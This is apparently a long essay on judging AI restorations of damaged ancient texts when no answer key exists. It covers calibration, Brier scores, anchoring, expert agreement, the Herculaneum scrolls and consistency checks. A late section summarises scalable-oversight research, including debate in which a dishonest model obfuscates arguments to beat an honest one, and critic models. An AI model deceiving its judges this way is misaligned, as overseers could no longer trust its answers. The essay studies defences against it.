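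Lists may work better for words, which are easier to recognise, but in Ithaca's test the list omitted the right word for about one gap in five. An editor could shuffle the candidates and hide their percentages to reduce the influence of the top one, but that would discard useful information, because Ithaca's first suggestion is right far more often than any of the others.

Some evidence supports asking people for reasons against a suggestion. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on wrong AI suggestions when they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. But the measures that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. They might also make people reject good suggestions, as in the experiment that Collins criticised. Philologists may find such measures less frustrating than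 most people do, since they already have to explain what is wrong with rival readings when they publish.

### A second reader who has not seen the suggestion

A second expert can check the first one's work only if the same suggestion has not influenced both. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bones. Their agreement on whole examinations, measured on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the same AI tool. Some of that increase may reflect better readings, but people who have all seen the same answer tend to agree even when it is wrong. When most of the radiologists contradicted the tool, they were right in 76 of 86 instances.

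The evidence is less clear on whether a second reader who does see the first opinion should know it came from a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which wrong advice did harm whether it was labelled as coming from a person or an AI system.

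For a damaged text, the second reader should start with the photographs and a bare transcription, without the first editor's restorations. This safeguard is the hardest to arrange, because few people may be able to read a particular script or dialect. Editors could reserve it for restorations that a historical argument depends on. Even without seeing the first editor's restorations, the second reader may remember an older edition that the model also learned from.

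### Why confidence doesn't settle it

People usually feel surer of an answer after a machine has supported it. In the tumour study by Rosbach and colleagues, experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale. Their estimates also became more accurate, so some of this added confidence was justified. The researchers knew this only because they had reference counts of the cells. Experts who were more confident with the AI system's help also tended to rely on it more.

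Confidence can rise without a new look at the evidence. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* studied trainee radiologists who reconsidered mammograms after seeing an AI system's assessment. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI system more than their first judgement.

Such trust may be reasonable if the system has a good record on similar cases. But when nobody can score the answers, a rise in confidence looks the same whether the suggestion was right or wrong. Suppose the epigraphers in the Erythrae experiment had also rated their confidence. Those who saw "generals" first and those who saw "prytaneis" first might each have become surer of the word they saw first. The stone had only one of the two words, so at least one group would have become more confident in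 a wrong answer.

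## Whether stated confidence can be trusted without an answer key

The epigraphers in that experiment would also see a percentage beside each word. If the model gave "generals" 70 per cent, most of them would read that as a seven-in-ten chance that the stone originally had that word. That would be reasonable if the model's 70 per cent suggestions had been right seven times in ten, but nobody can check that for lost text.

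### Scoring a probability

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Among restorations it rates 80 per cent likely to be correct, about four in five are. Researchers often score probabilities with the Brier score, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) defines as the mean of (*p* − *y*)². Here *p* is the stated probability that an answer is correct, and *y* is 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better.

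Suppose three models fill the same ten gaps and each gets six right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for every gap | 0.24 |
| B | 80% for five gaps (four right), 40% for the other five (two right) | 0.20 |
| C | 95% for every gap | 0.36 |

Model C is badly overconfident. A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B scores better because its percentages help an editor tell good restorations from bad ones, while A's never do. Researchers call this ability "discrimination", and a model needs it as well as calibration to be useful.

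The Brier score also gives a judge no reason to exaggerate. If she thinks the chance is *q* but states *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

But the formula can't be used without a value for *y*. At Erythrae, a forecast of 70 per cent for "generals" would score 0.09 if the stone had that word and 0.49 if it had any other, and nobody knows which score to record.

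### What a model's percentage refers to

Ithaca's percentage reflects patterns in its training texts, but an editor wants to know what one mason cut on one stone. The percentage can be a poor guide to that because Ithaca has no access to the damaged strokes, and its training texts include editors' guesses and over-represent the cities and periods from which many inscriptions happen to survive.

Assael and colleagues defend training on those guesses. They say it would be circular only if Ithaca were meant to give a single, objectively true answer, whereas it offers plausible suggestions for a scholar to consider. This is a good defence of the list as a source of ideas but a weaker one of the percentages, because a reader will take 70 per cent as a claim about the truth.

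The percentage also applies to one exact string, so two restorations with the same meaning get separate percentages. An account on papyrus from late Roman Egypt lists a place whose name begins Aph-. McGovern and colleagues report that Apollo Restore's first two suggestions were "of Aphrodite's city" and simply "of Aphrodite". Both mean the town of Aphroditopolis, so a historian who only wants to know which town it was should add their probabilities. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar method for chatbots, which groups a model's sampled answers by meaning before measuring its uncertainty.

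Design choices also change the stated confidence. Ithaca softens its training targets by 10 per cent, a technique called label smoothing. In its usual form, with 24 letters, the target for the correct letter is 0.9 + 0.1/24, or about 0.904, instead of 1, and the target for each of the others is about 0.004. If Ithaca applies this to letters, as its description suggests, a network that matched its targets exactly would give only about 90 per cent to a letter that nobody could doubt. Multiplying the letter probabilities for a gap in a fixed formula would then give 55 per cent for six letters and 36 per cent for ten.

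Other programs combine the letter probabilities differently. Cullhed and Thörn Cleland (2026), in *Stoicheia*, rank a newer Greek model's suggestions by the average log-probability per letter, so that long words aren't ranked lower merely for being long. For the same six letters, that average would convert back to a probability of 90 per cent. A historian would probably treat a word marked 90 per cent very differently from one marked 55, although both figures come from the same letter probabilities.

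Smoothing may still improve calibration by lowering the confidence of a network that would otherwise be overconfident. Researchers can find out only by comparing the percentages with known answers, and they need to do this even when a model is highly accurate. On Ithaca's own test inscriptions, Stoicheia's first suggestion was right 74.5 per cent of the time, against 63.0 per cent for Ithaca. But Cullhed and Thörn Cleland acknowledge that they have not analysed Stoicheia's calibration and that it always gives an answer, with no measure of confidence. They contrast it with an older, rule-based program for marking long and short vowels, which leaves 40 per cent of the doubtful vowels unmarked because the evidence doesn't settle them. They point out that a model that always answers is the more useful kind only if an editor can tell which of its answers to trust.

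### Five hundred flags in Psellus

Logion gives each word it flags as suspicious a score that looks even more impressive than a percentage. In their chapter of the volume by Battezzato and colleagues, Yuecheng Li and Johannes Haubold examined 500 of these flags in the works of Michael Psellus, because they wanted a complete run of results, good and bad, instead of a few brilliant examples. The model had trained on four-fifths of Psellus's works and searched the remaining fifth for words it could improve by changing one letter.

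The score, written ρ (rho), turns the ratio that Cowen-Breen and colleagues used in 2023 the other way up, so the most suspicious words have the highest scores:

ρ = confidence / chance

"Confidence" is the probability that Logion gives to its best replacement, and "chance" is the probability that it gives to the transmitted word.

The highest score went to αδριαντοποιητικη, which is not a Greek word. Logion proposed adding a nu to make ανδριαντοποιητικη, "the art of making statues". It gave the replacement a probability of 0.055 and the printed form 2.12 × 10⁻¹⁰, so ρ is about 259 million. (The report prints 261,144,333, presumably because the program used unrounded figures.)

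The correction is certainly right, since Jakob Barnes and Maria Giovanna Sandri confirmed it from the manuscripts in another chapter. Yet Logion's "confidence" in it was only 5.5 per cent, because many other words could have stood in that sentence. That figure is far too low as the probability that the correction is right.

Reading ρ as odds of 259 million to one would be equally wrong. To find the odds that a copyist changed the word, an editor would have to multiply ρ by the chance that someone copying the replacement would write the transmitted word by mistake. If that chance were one in a million, the odds in favour of the correction would be about 259 to 1 for the statue-making word, but a word with a ρ of 1,000 would have odds of 1,000 to 1 against. The true chance varies with the letters, the handwriting and the copyist, and ρ doesn't account for it except by limiting how much the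 replacement may differ from the transmitted word.

Li and Haubold sorted the flags into six categories. One of these, "bad data", covers errors from preparing the text, such as half of a word split across two pages.

| Verdict | First 50 flags | Last 50 flags | All 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good flag, good suggestion | 34 | 2 | 91 |
| Good flag, bad suggestion | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| Plausible flag | 3 | 3 | 43 |
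| Uncertain flag | 2 | 9 | 58 |
| Bad flag | 6 | 33 | 278 |
| Bad data | 3 | 1 | 15 |

ρ is useful for deciding which flags to read first. The second group of 50 contained 17 good flags with good suggestions, the third contained seven, and no later group contained more than nine. An editor could turn a flag's position in the list into a rough probability, starting at 68 per cent for the first 50.

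That would be a mistake for the errors that interest editors most. Of the 34 successes among the first 50 flags, 12 were digitisation errors, nine were misprints, ten were places where an editor had misread a manuscript, one was a poor editorial choice, and only two were mistakes by copyists. The first 50 flags contained 9 per cent of the 23 copyists' errors in the whole report, compared with 47 per cent of the other successes. The first 100 contained nine of the 23, about twice what an even spread would give, so ρ still helped somewhat. But the 68 per cent success rate comes almost entirely from mistakes that somebody could confirm by checking a book or manuscript, and it would be far too optimistic for those that only reasoning can establish.

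Some flags with very high scores were wrong. Flag 19 would replace ποτέον, "one must drink", with δοτέον, "one must give", although the original makes sense. Many of the bad flags occur because Logion tends to replace rare grammatical forms with common ones. Eleven of them mark a verb or participle in the future tense, and in nine of those Logion suggested the present. An editor who knows this can discount a high score when the replacement is just a more common form of the same word.

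Logion also tends to change feminine forms to masculine ones, usually wrongly, but she can't dismiss every flag of this kind. Flag 24 is in a sentence that sends "the Aeschyluses and the Stesichoruses" to hell, however well they charm the masses with their "courts" (αὐλαῖς). Logion suggested the masculine αὐλοῖς, "flutes", which is clearly right and which an earlier editor had already printed.

Li and Haubold acknowledge that the verdicts are judgements too. In one flag they called plausible, Logion suggested the manuscripts' δέ in place of a modern editor's γε, and either particle could be right. Depending on how many of the plausible and uncertain flags found a real problem, between 72 and 82 per cent of the first 50 flags were good, and between 8 and 32 per cent of the last 50. The range is wider at the bottom of the list, where fewer of the errors are obvious. Li and Haubold also give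 only one verdict for each flag, so their figures don't measure how often two philologists would disagree.

### Calibrating on answers that can be checked

When there is no answer key, researchers usually calibrate the model's confidence on questions that have one. They hide surviving text, record the probability the model gives each suggestion, and count how often suggestions at each level are right. If suggestions given 90 per cent are right only 75 per cent of the time, they correct 90 to 75 and apply the same correction to real gaps.

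This method assumes that

P(right | confidence *s*, real gap) = P(right | confidence *s*, hidden text)

Suggestions with the same stated confidence must be right equally often for artificial gaps and real ones. Real gaps can be harder on average, as long as the model's confidence falls to match. The method fails if something makes real gaps harder without lowering the model's confidence.

For example, suppose a model states 80 per cent confidence in many of its suggestions for hidden text. Nine-tenths of these suggestions are for formulas, where it is right 85 per cent of the time, and the rest are for names, where it is right 35 per cent of the time. Overall it is right 80 per cent of the time, so it looks perfectly calibrated. On real stones, however, editors have already filled most of the formulas. If names make up half of the remaining gaps where the model states 80 per cent confidence,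 the same model will be right only 60 per cent of the time, and nobody will see the drop because there is no answer key.

Researchers can correct for differences they can observe, such as the length of a gap. McGovern and colleagues found that gaps of one to three letters made up about 69 per cent of their labelled test data. On documentary papyri, Apollo Restore's first suggestion was right 60.3 per cent of the time for gaps of up to ten letters, but 43.2 per cent when every length up to 20 counted equally. Calibrating confidence separately for each length would correct for this difference, at least where the length is known. Correcting for whatever made a good editor give up on filling a gap is much harder.

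On the six new inscriptions from Cullhed's earlier test, Stoicheia's accuracy was 64.4 per cent, about ten points lower than on the older ones. The two tests used different procedures, so the size of the drop is imprecise. But if the model's stated probabilities fell by less than its accuracy, it would be overconfident on new texts.

Calibrating a model's confidence on editors' restorations of real gaps would give only the probability that an editor would agree with the model. Apollo Restore's first suggestion matched the editor's in 47.8 per cent of real gaps in inscriptions.

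Research on language models suggests that calibration carries over best between similar tasks. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that corrections fitted on one set of mathematics questions, GSM8K, also improved calibration on a harder set, GSMHard. Corrections fitted on the harder set generally worsened calibration on the easier one. This is mildly encouraging for restoration, where the checkable cases are usually the easier ones, but both sets were mathematics.

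Studies conflict on whether confidence training on one kind of question helps with another. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no consistent benefit across factual recall, logic and mathematics. But *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model only on mathematics and found that its calibration also improved on obscure factual questions, even though it answered very few of them correctly. So a model can learn something general about when it is likely to be wrong.

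Training a calibrator on varied tasks may help. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that corrections carried over best between tasks that needed similar thinking, but a calibrator trained on a wide mix of tasks did best on a benchmark it had not seen. For restoration, this suggests calibrating on names, numbers, verse and newly found fragments as well as random stretches of prose. Researchers would also have to recheck the calibration after changing the model, since *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) found that large changes in the model's internal workings could make an earlier calibration less reliable.

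All of these experiments used questions with known answers. *UQ* (2025) comes closer to the real problem because it asks language models questions that nobody had solved. AI "validators" screen the proposed answers before people review them. The researchers measured the validators' accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are similarly hard and varied but have known answers. They warn that the validators are often wrong, and use them mainly to rule out bad answers, much as an epigrapher uses a letter count. Someone may eventually solve one of the open questions, which would provide a check on the validators' verdict, but most lost text will never be recovered.

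### When a chatbot states its own confidence

Users of a general chatbot rarely see its internal probabilities, so they may ask how sure it is, but the reply can be almost useless. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8 out of 100. A right answer had a 0.47 chance of getting a higher figure than a wrong one, slightly worse than guessing. The model also answered confidently when a question rested on a false premise and so had no correct answer. Three other small models separated right from wrong answers about as badly.

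Recalibration can't fix figures like these, because if right and wrong answers receive the same number, the best it can do is replace every number with the model's average accuracy. The model then becomes Model A in the earlier example.

A model's measured confidence can also depend on how it is asked. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that one model's stated confidence changed mainly with the length of the conversation, not with the evidence. The researchers also measured the probability that a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its own answer is true. That probability separated right answers from wrong ones much better, and it barely changed when they merely repeated the question.

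*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It used three measures of a model's confidence to choose which answers to reword more cautiously, in the hope of helping readers spot the wrong ones. None of the measures did better than rewording every answer. Specialised restoration models may do better, since their probabilities come directly from the task of predicting missing letters, but that also needs testing.

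### Two dates for one inscription

Dates also raise the question of what a probability describes. The *Res Gestae Divi Augusti*, the emperor Augustus's own account of his achievements, survives on the walls of a temple in Ankara. When DeepMind gave the text to Aeneas, the model produced a distribution of possible dates with a smaller peak at about 10–1 BC and a larger one at AD 10–20. DeepMind said in its announcement that this captured both main scholarly hypotheses "in a quantitative way".

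Augustus finished the text only once, so the peaks could represent uncertainty about when he did. They could also represent disagreement among the historians whose dates the model learned from. The training method makes the second possibility hard to dismiss. Assael and colleagues trained Ithaca, on which Aeneas builds, to assign probabilities to decades. If historians dated an inscription to 300–250 BC, the target was 20 per cent for each of the five decades. Training would then penalise the network for putting all its probability on one decade, even the right one.

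A model can still learn more than the individual labels contain, because other inscriptions with similar wording may have narrower dates. For example, Ithaca favoured one end of the historians' range for an inscription from Delos. According to Science News, Aeneas found similarities between the *Res Gestae* and texts from each of the two periods. The two peaks may therefore come from real features of its language, although the dates of those other texts are also historians' estimates.

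Alison Cooley, a specialist in inscriptions who worked on Aeneas, tested it on the *Res Gestae*. In the University of Warwick's *AI meets antiquity*, she says that the text is full of irrelevant dates and that scholars disagree significantly about when it was written. She found that Aeneas handled the text's ambiguous features accurately and picked up clues in its spelling and vocabulary. This is good evidence that the model wasn't just copying dates from the text. But while scholars still dispute the true date, the model's agreement with both sides can't show that the relative heights of the peaks are right.

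The larger peak doesn't settle the debate either, because Augustus died in the middle of it, in AD 14. Historians are split over whether the text dates from his lifetime, according to a news report quoted in Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*. In the same report, the Latinist Anne Rogerson warns that Aeneas may be less helpful with something truly unique, though she adds that most inscriptions are formulaic. An emperor's account of his own career is not a typical inscription, so good calibration on ordinary ones would be weak evidence of good calibration on this one.

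Good calibration may also depend on the labels. *Probabilistic Dating of Historical Manuscripts via Evidential Deep Regression* (2026) tested three methods of estimating a date range for a manuscript. Each method's ranges should have contained the target date 90 per cent of the time. The best method's ranges did so 92.6 per cent of the time and the worst's 79.7 per cent, which showed that the worst method was seriously overconfident. But the target dates were the midpoints of centuries, which a model could predict almost perfectly without identifying when any manuscript was actually written.

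Agreement among historians can mislead a model more than their disagreements do. When most scholars accepted the old rule about three-stroke sigmas, a model trained on their dates could have confidently dated the decree about Egesta to the 450s BC, about forty years too early. To separate uncertainty about the past from disagreement among historians, researchers could test a model on inscriptions that name a datable official, after hiding the name and any other direct clue to the date. They could then check whether the peaks to which it gave 70 per cent probability contained the true date 70 per cent of the time.

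### How consistent are the judges?

If experts supply the answer key, researchers need to know how often they would give the same verdict. Raw agreement can look better than it is. Suppose two philologists each reject 80 of 100 flags and give the same verdict on 86. If they had rejected 80 per cent at random, they would still have agreed about 68 times. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

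Here κ is (0.86 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.56, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

McGovern and colleagues report agreement of κ = 0.67 between scholars who compared two models' restorations of the same documentary papyri. That is fairly good for a question on which reasonable people can differ, but it is a single figure for one kind of text. Only one scholar judged the literary papyri, where a measure of agreement would have been useful. Researchers could also show each scholar some of the same gaps again a few weeks later to test for consistency. A scholar who often contradicts her earlier verdicts can't provide a reliable answer key, even if her average closely matches a colleague's.

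The wording of the question matters too. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* recommends asking for the probability that the chosen answer is correct, training people to use the scale and telling them how they will be scored. Converting a slider that runs from "guessing" to "certain" into a scale of 0 to 1 doesn't make it a measure of probability. Researchers can tell whether a rise in confidence, such as the historians reported with Aeneas, reflects overconfidence only if they know what the numbers mean. They could then mix hidden text with real gaps, without telling the judges which is which, and calculate a Brier score from the hidden text. Applying that score to the real gaps would mean assuming, as with models, that the judges' probabilities are as accurate there as on the hidden text.

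Disagreement between judges sets a minimum on their average error, even without an answer key. If two epigraphers assign probabilities *p* and *r* to the same reading, their average Brier score must be at least ((*p* − *r*)/2)², whatever the original text was. If one gives "generals" 90 per cent and the other gives it 20, their average score can't be better than about 0.12, so at least one of their probabilities is far from the truth.

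Agreement provides no such guarantee. In one of the medieval documents from Bologna, the hidden word was the man's name Gierard. Zhang and colleagues note that Aeneas was the only model to offer potentially correct solutions, including Dominic, Lambert and Rambert. If two palaeographers had each given "Lambert" a probability of 90 per cent, the formula would have put the minimum at zero, but each would have scored 0.81 for the wrong name.

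## Cross-checking and debate as substitutes for an answer key

The two palaeographers who chose "Lambert" would have agreed on the wrong reading. Scholars still treat agreement as evidence, often with good reason. In the volume by Battezzato and colleagues, Graziosi cites the Italian classicist Sebastiano Timpanaro, who called philology "a collective effort" and thought a conjecture most trustworthy when different editors had reached it independently.

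Whether two judges reach their answers independently matters more than whether they agree. Suppose each gets 70 per cent of yes/no questions right, and their mistakes are independent. They are both right 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both wrong 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so they agree on 58 per cent of the questions, and about 84 per cent of their agreed answers are right (49/58). If one judge copies the other, they always agree but are still right only 70 per cent of the time, so their agreement adds nothing. If one copies the other on half of the questions and answers the rest independently, about 75 per cent of their agreed answers are right.

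A restorer can be wrong in many more ways than a judge answering yes or no, so independent agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is right. If there were ten equally tempting wrong words for a gap, two mistaken judges would pick the same one only a tenth of the time, and their agreed answers would be right 98 per cent of the time. But wrong answers are rarely equally tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time, on average. With that much overlap, the judges' agreed answers would be right only 86 per cent of the time.

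Editors apply the same reasoning to manuscripts. If a scribe copied one surviving manuscript from another, the copy adds no evidence for the readings they share. Editors recognise such copies mainly by shared mistakes, because two scribes working independently can easily both preserve the true text but are unlikely to make the same peculiar error. A common error is much weaker evidence of copying, since any scribe might make it.

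### Eight emendations in Psellus

In another chapter of the same volume, Olivia May and Leyla Ozbek compare eight of Logion's suggestions for the text of Michael Psellus with the work of scribes and earlier editors. Logion worked from only one printed text, without the notes in which editors record manuscript variants and rejected conjectures, so it couldn't have copied a suggestion from those notes.

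Two of the eight match earlier conjectures. In a letter to a sultan, the manuscript has Isaiah "wisely" (σοφῶς) proclaiming a prophecy. Logion proposed "clearly" (σαφῶς), which the editors Westerink and Duffy had already suggested in a note. May and Ozbek find this reading attractive because the letter keeps stressing how clearly the prophets speak. In another letter, Logion changed μή πω to μή πως, the standard Greek idiom for a fear that something may happen. A reviewer, Diamantopoulos, had made the same change in 1941.

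Logion also recovered readings from manuscripts that it had never seen. In Psellus's history, an emperor's council praises a treaty as if it had come down from heaven. Modern editors print δέλτον ("tablet"), a change that Konstantinos Sathas made without comment in 1874. Logion proposed δέλτων ("tablets"), the reading in the only manuscript. May and Ozbek suspect that Sathas was thinking of Moses, whereas Psellus meant an older Greek image of tablets kept in heaven.

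But Logion's suggestions can also match a scribe's mistake. In one of Psellus's poems, a man about to make a dangerous voyage gives his possessions "to someone" (τῳ). Logion suggested replacing this rare form with the ordinary word for "the", which leaves the verb without the recipient it needs. The scribe of a manuscript in Paris had made the same mistake. Barnes and Sandri describe a similar case in their chapter. The only manuscript of one passage has the name Democritus in the nominative, and a modern editor changed it to the genitive, which the sentence requires. Logion suggested changing it back to the nominative.

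Neither scribe influenced Logion directly. Barnes and Sandri note that it sometimes makes the same mistakes as Byzantine scribes because it tends to make a text more ordinary and repetitive. Psellus, for example, explains that the word for rime, πάχνη, comes from a phrase meaning "frozen foam" (πεπηγμένη ἄχνη). Logion suggested replacing ἄχνη with πάχνη, which would have ruined the etymology.

Two sources that share a bias can make the same mistake without any contact. When Logion's suggestion matches an earlier scholar's, an editor should ask whether a preference for familiar words could explain the match. That preference could easily explain the match on μή πως, which Logion would probably have suggested whatever Psellus wrote. May and Ozbek chose their eight examples to illustrate different situations, so the examples don't show how often such matches are right.

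### Reading scrolls without opening them

The researchers who read the carbonised scrolls from Herculaneum have tried to keep several kinds of mistake independent of one another. The scrolls are too brittle to unroll, so since 2023 a public competition, the Vesuvius Challenge, has offered prizes for reading them from X-ray scans. Software traces the rolled papyrus through the scan and flattens it digitally, and a machine-learning model then marks where it detects ink. The ink and the papyrus are both largely carbon, so people often can't see the ink in the scan. A model trained on Greek text might fill in whichever letters were likely from context.

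The ink models cannot learn any Greek because they examine microscopically small regions and estimate only whether each one contains ink. Their training includes no letters, words or transcriptions, and letters appear only when the software puts the regions together. Dow's rule that editors should judge each damaged letter without looking at the context has the same purpose.

Luke Farritor, a contestant, found the first word, πορφύρας ("purple"), in 2023, and according to the University of Kentucky, another contestant, Youssef Nader, soon found it independently in the same area. Farritor had trained his model on a crackle pattern visible in the scans, and Nader had adapted models trained on photographs of opened fragments. Their methods were fairly independent, but they used the same scan, so a flaw in it could have misled both.

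For the Vesuvius Challenge's 2023 grand prize, papyrologists spent a month reviewing anonymised entries. Vesuvius Challenge (2024) reported that each papyrologist, working independently, recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other. A technical team reran the winners' code to check that nobody had planted letters. Different contestants' models had also produced very similar images of the same area. But papyrologists who read the same image separately can correct only each other's misreadings, and a convincing false letter in the image would mislead them all.

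A better scan later provided a check that agreement could not, and it is probably as close to an answer key as readers of a sealed scroll will get. Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus*, report that scanning the prize-winning scroll again at about three times the resolution made the ink directly visible. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) says that the ink matches the 2023 text "one-to-one".

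Angelotti and colleagues also read everything that survives of another scroll, the lower parts of 22 columns of a work on ethics. Nine papyrologists transcribed the text and accepted a reading only if the traced surface lay tightly against the papyrus, the letters looked the same in repeated images or runs of the model, and colleagues had endorsed the reading independently or settled it by consensus. Consensus is weaker evidence than independent endorsement, because one persuasive colleague can convince the others.

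The training could also have repeated mistakes. People marked what looked like ink, relying partly on earlier models' output, and the researchers trained the next models on those marks. So a false stroke that survived one round could have looked better supported in the next. Angelotti and colleagues say they marked ink conservatively, and they left 33 of about 860 square centimetres undeciphered. Where the papyrus is missing, their proposals are ordinary restorations, which no scan can confirm.

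Tracing the scroll still took about 25 hours of manual work for each of its 31 turns. The Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026) describes the system as "semi-automated" and acknowledges that when no ink appears, the team doesn't always know which stage has failed. The competition is now offering $1 million for the next complete scroll, according to FBC News' *Complete text of carbonised Herculaneum scroll unlocked* (2026).

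### Contradictions and repeated answers

AI researchers have developed several methods that use no answer key. The simplest is to look for contradictions. If a model dates a decree to 350 BC and its amendment to 360 BC, ten years earlier, at least one date is wrong. If it gives "generals" a 70 per cent probability of filling a gap in one conversation, and gives "prytaneis" 50 per cent for the same gap in another, the two add up to 120 per cent, so at least one is too high. Neither contradiction shows which answer to change.

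Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed consistency tests for systems that outperform their judges in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They found that even a very strong chess program sometimes gave different evaluations of equivalent positions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka and colleagues applied similar tests to language models' predictions of future events. The models that contradicted themselves less also tended to predict the outcomes more accurately.

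Asking the same question twice can also expose mistakes. The digitisation project Source Library had a model transcribe 393 pages of a Greek manuscript twice from the same images. The two versions agreed on only about 62 per cent of the words. Wherever they differed, at least one was wrong, so the average error rate must have been at least 19 per cent. Full agreement would have shown only that the model was repeatable, because a program that always gives its most probable answer will make the same mistakes each time.

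Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether an answer is more likely to be right when a model repeats it. In the study, 53 students on a computer science course collected 50 answers per question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On difficult science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 per cent of the time in 77 per cent of cases. Its usual answer was wrong in 48 per cent of those cases, compared with about 52 per cent of all cases, so its most consistent answers were only slightly more likely to be right. Agreement was a somewhat better guide for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, particularly when it reasoned step by step. These are old models, and newer ones may do better, but a user would have to test that on questions with known answers.

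### Debate and criticism

In a debate, a second model looks for flaws in the first model's answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two models defend different answers and take turns replying to each other, then a weaker judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winner. The method rests on the assumption that defending a lie is harder than exposing one, which would make honest argument the best strategy.

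In their main experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. When debaters chose six pixels to reveal, the judge was right 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.4 per cent for six random pixels. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debates in words in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't see, and the judges could check that the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88 per cent of questions about the story right, compared with 60 per cent without a debate.

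Much of this benefit probably came from the debaters having read a story that was hidden from the judge. Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested more kinds of question in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. On other questions, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone. Debaters who argue over a damaged inscription can't quote the missing words, but they may know of parallels that the judge has never read.

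The dispute over Draco's law was a debate of this kind. Köhler proposed "starting unjust blows", and Drerup and later Harris replied with passages that anybody could look up. In a debate about the Erythrae decree, by contrast, one model would cite decrees proposed by generals, the other would cite decrees proposed by prytaneis, and all the decrees would be genuine. A judge who had to pick a winner would reward the better advocate, so the rules should also let her say that the evidence doesn't settle the question.

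A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that an honest opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025), addresses this by having one model divide its claim into smaller claims and another estimate how likely each is to be true. They prove mathematically that an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Many historical arguments may not meet this condition, because one letter can decide whether a whole restoration is possible.

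Critiques are simpler, because one model lists the faults in an answer and a person checks them. William Saunders and colleagues found in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022) that people noticed about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries when they had a model's critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic on code in which people had planted mistakes. For naturally occurring bugs, reviewers preferred its critiques to those of human critics 63 per cent of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, though people working with it did so less often than the critic alone.

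Like an explanation, a critique is most useful when it is easy to check. An editor can test a claim about a damaged letter by looking at a photograph, but checking a claim that the Greek doesn't sound like Psellus may take as long as editing the passage. Debate and critiques can reveal an error only when they point the judge to evidence she can examine herself.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

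Economists have designed rules that pay people for honest answers even when nobody will ever know the truth. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), Drazen Prelec asked people for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others would give each answer. They score higher when their answer is more common than the group predicted, and when their predictions are accurate.

Suppose 60 per cent of a group of epigraphers choose "generals" and 40 per cent choose "prytaneis", but everyone predicted a split of 75 to 25. An answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. "Prytaneis" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "generals" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, so the minority answer wins.

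This can make sense when the minority knows something the majority doesn't. Most people who think that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania expect others to think so too. People who know that it is Harrisburg also expect many others to say Philadelphia, so Harrisburg is a more common answer than people predict. A scholar who knew that Köhler's phrase came from the law on assault might likewise have predicted that most colleagues would accept it anyway. As far as anyone knows, neither side at Erythrae has such information, so the score would reflect only the epigraphers' beliefs about each other.

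Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted a related method, peer prediction, for language models. A small model called the expert estimates how likely another model's answer is. It then reads the answer from the model under test and estimates again. The model under test earns

score = log P(other answer | tested answer) − log P(other answer)

A model scores 0.92 if its answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, and −0.69 if its answer lowers the estimate from 20 to 10 per cent. The process repeats for different pairs of models, and nobody needs to know which answers are true.

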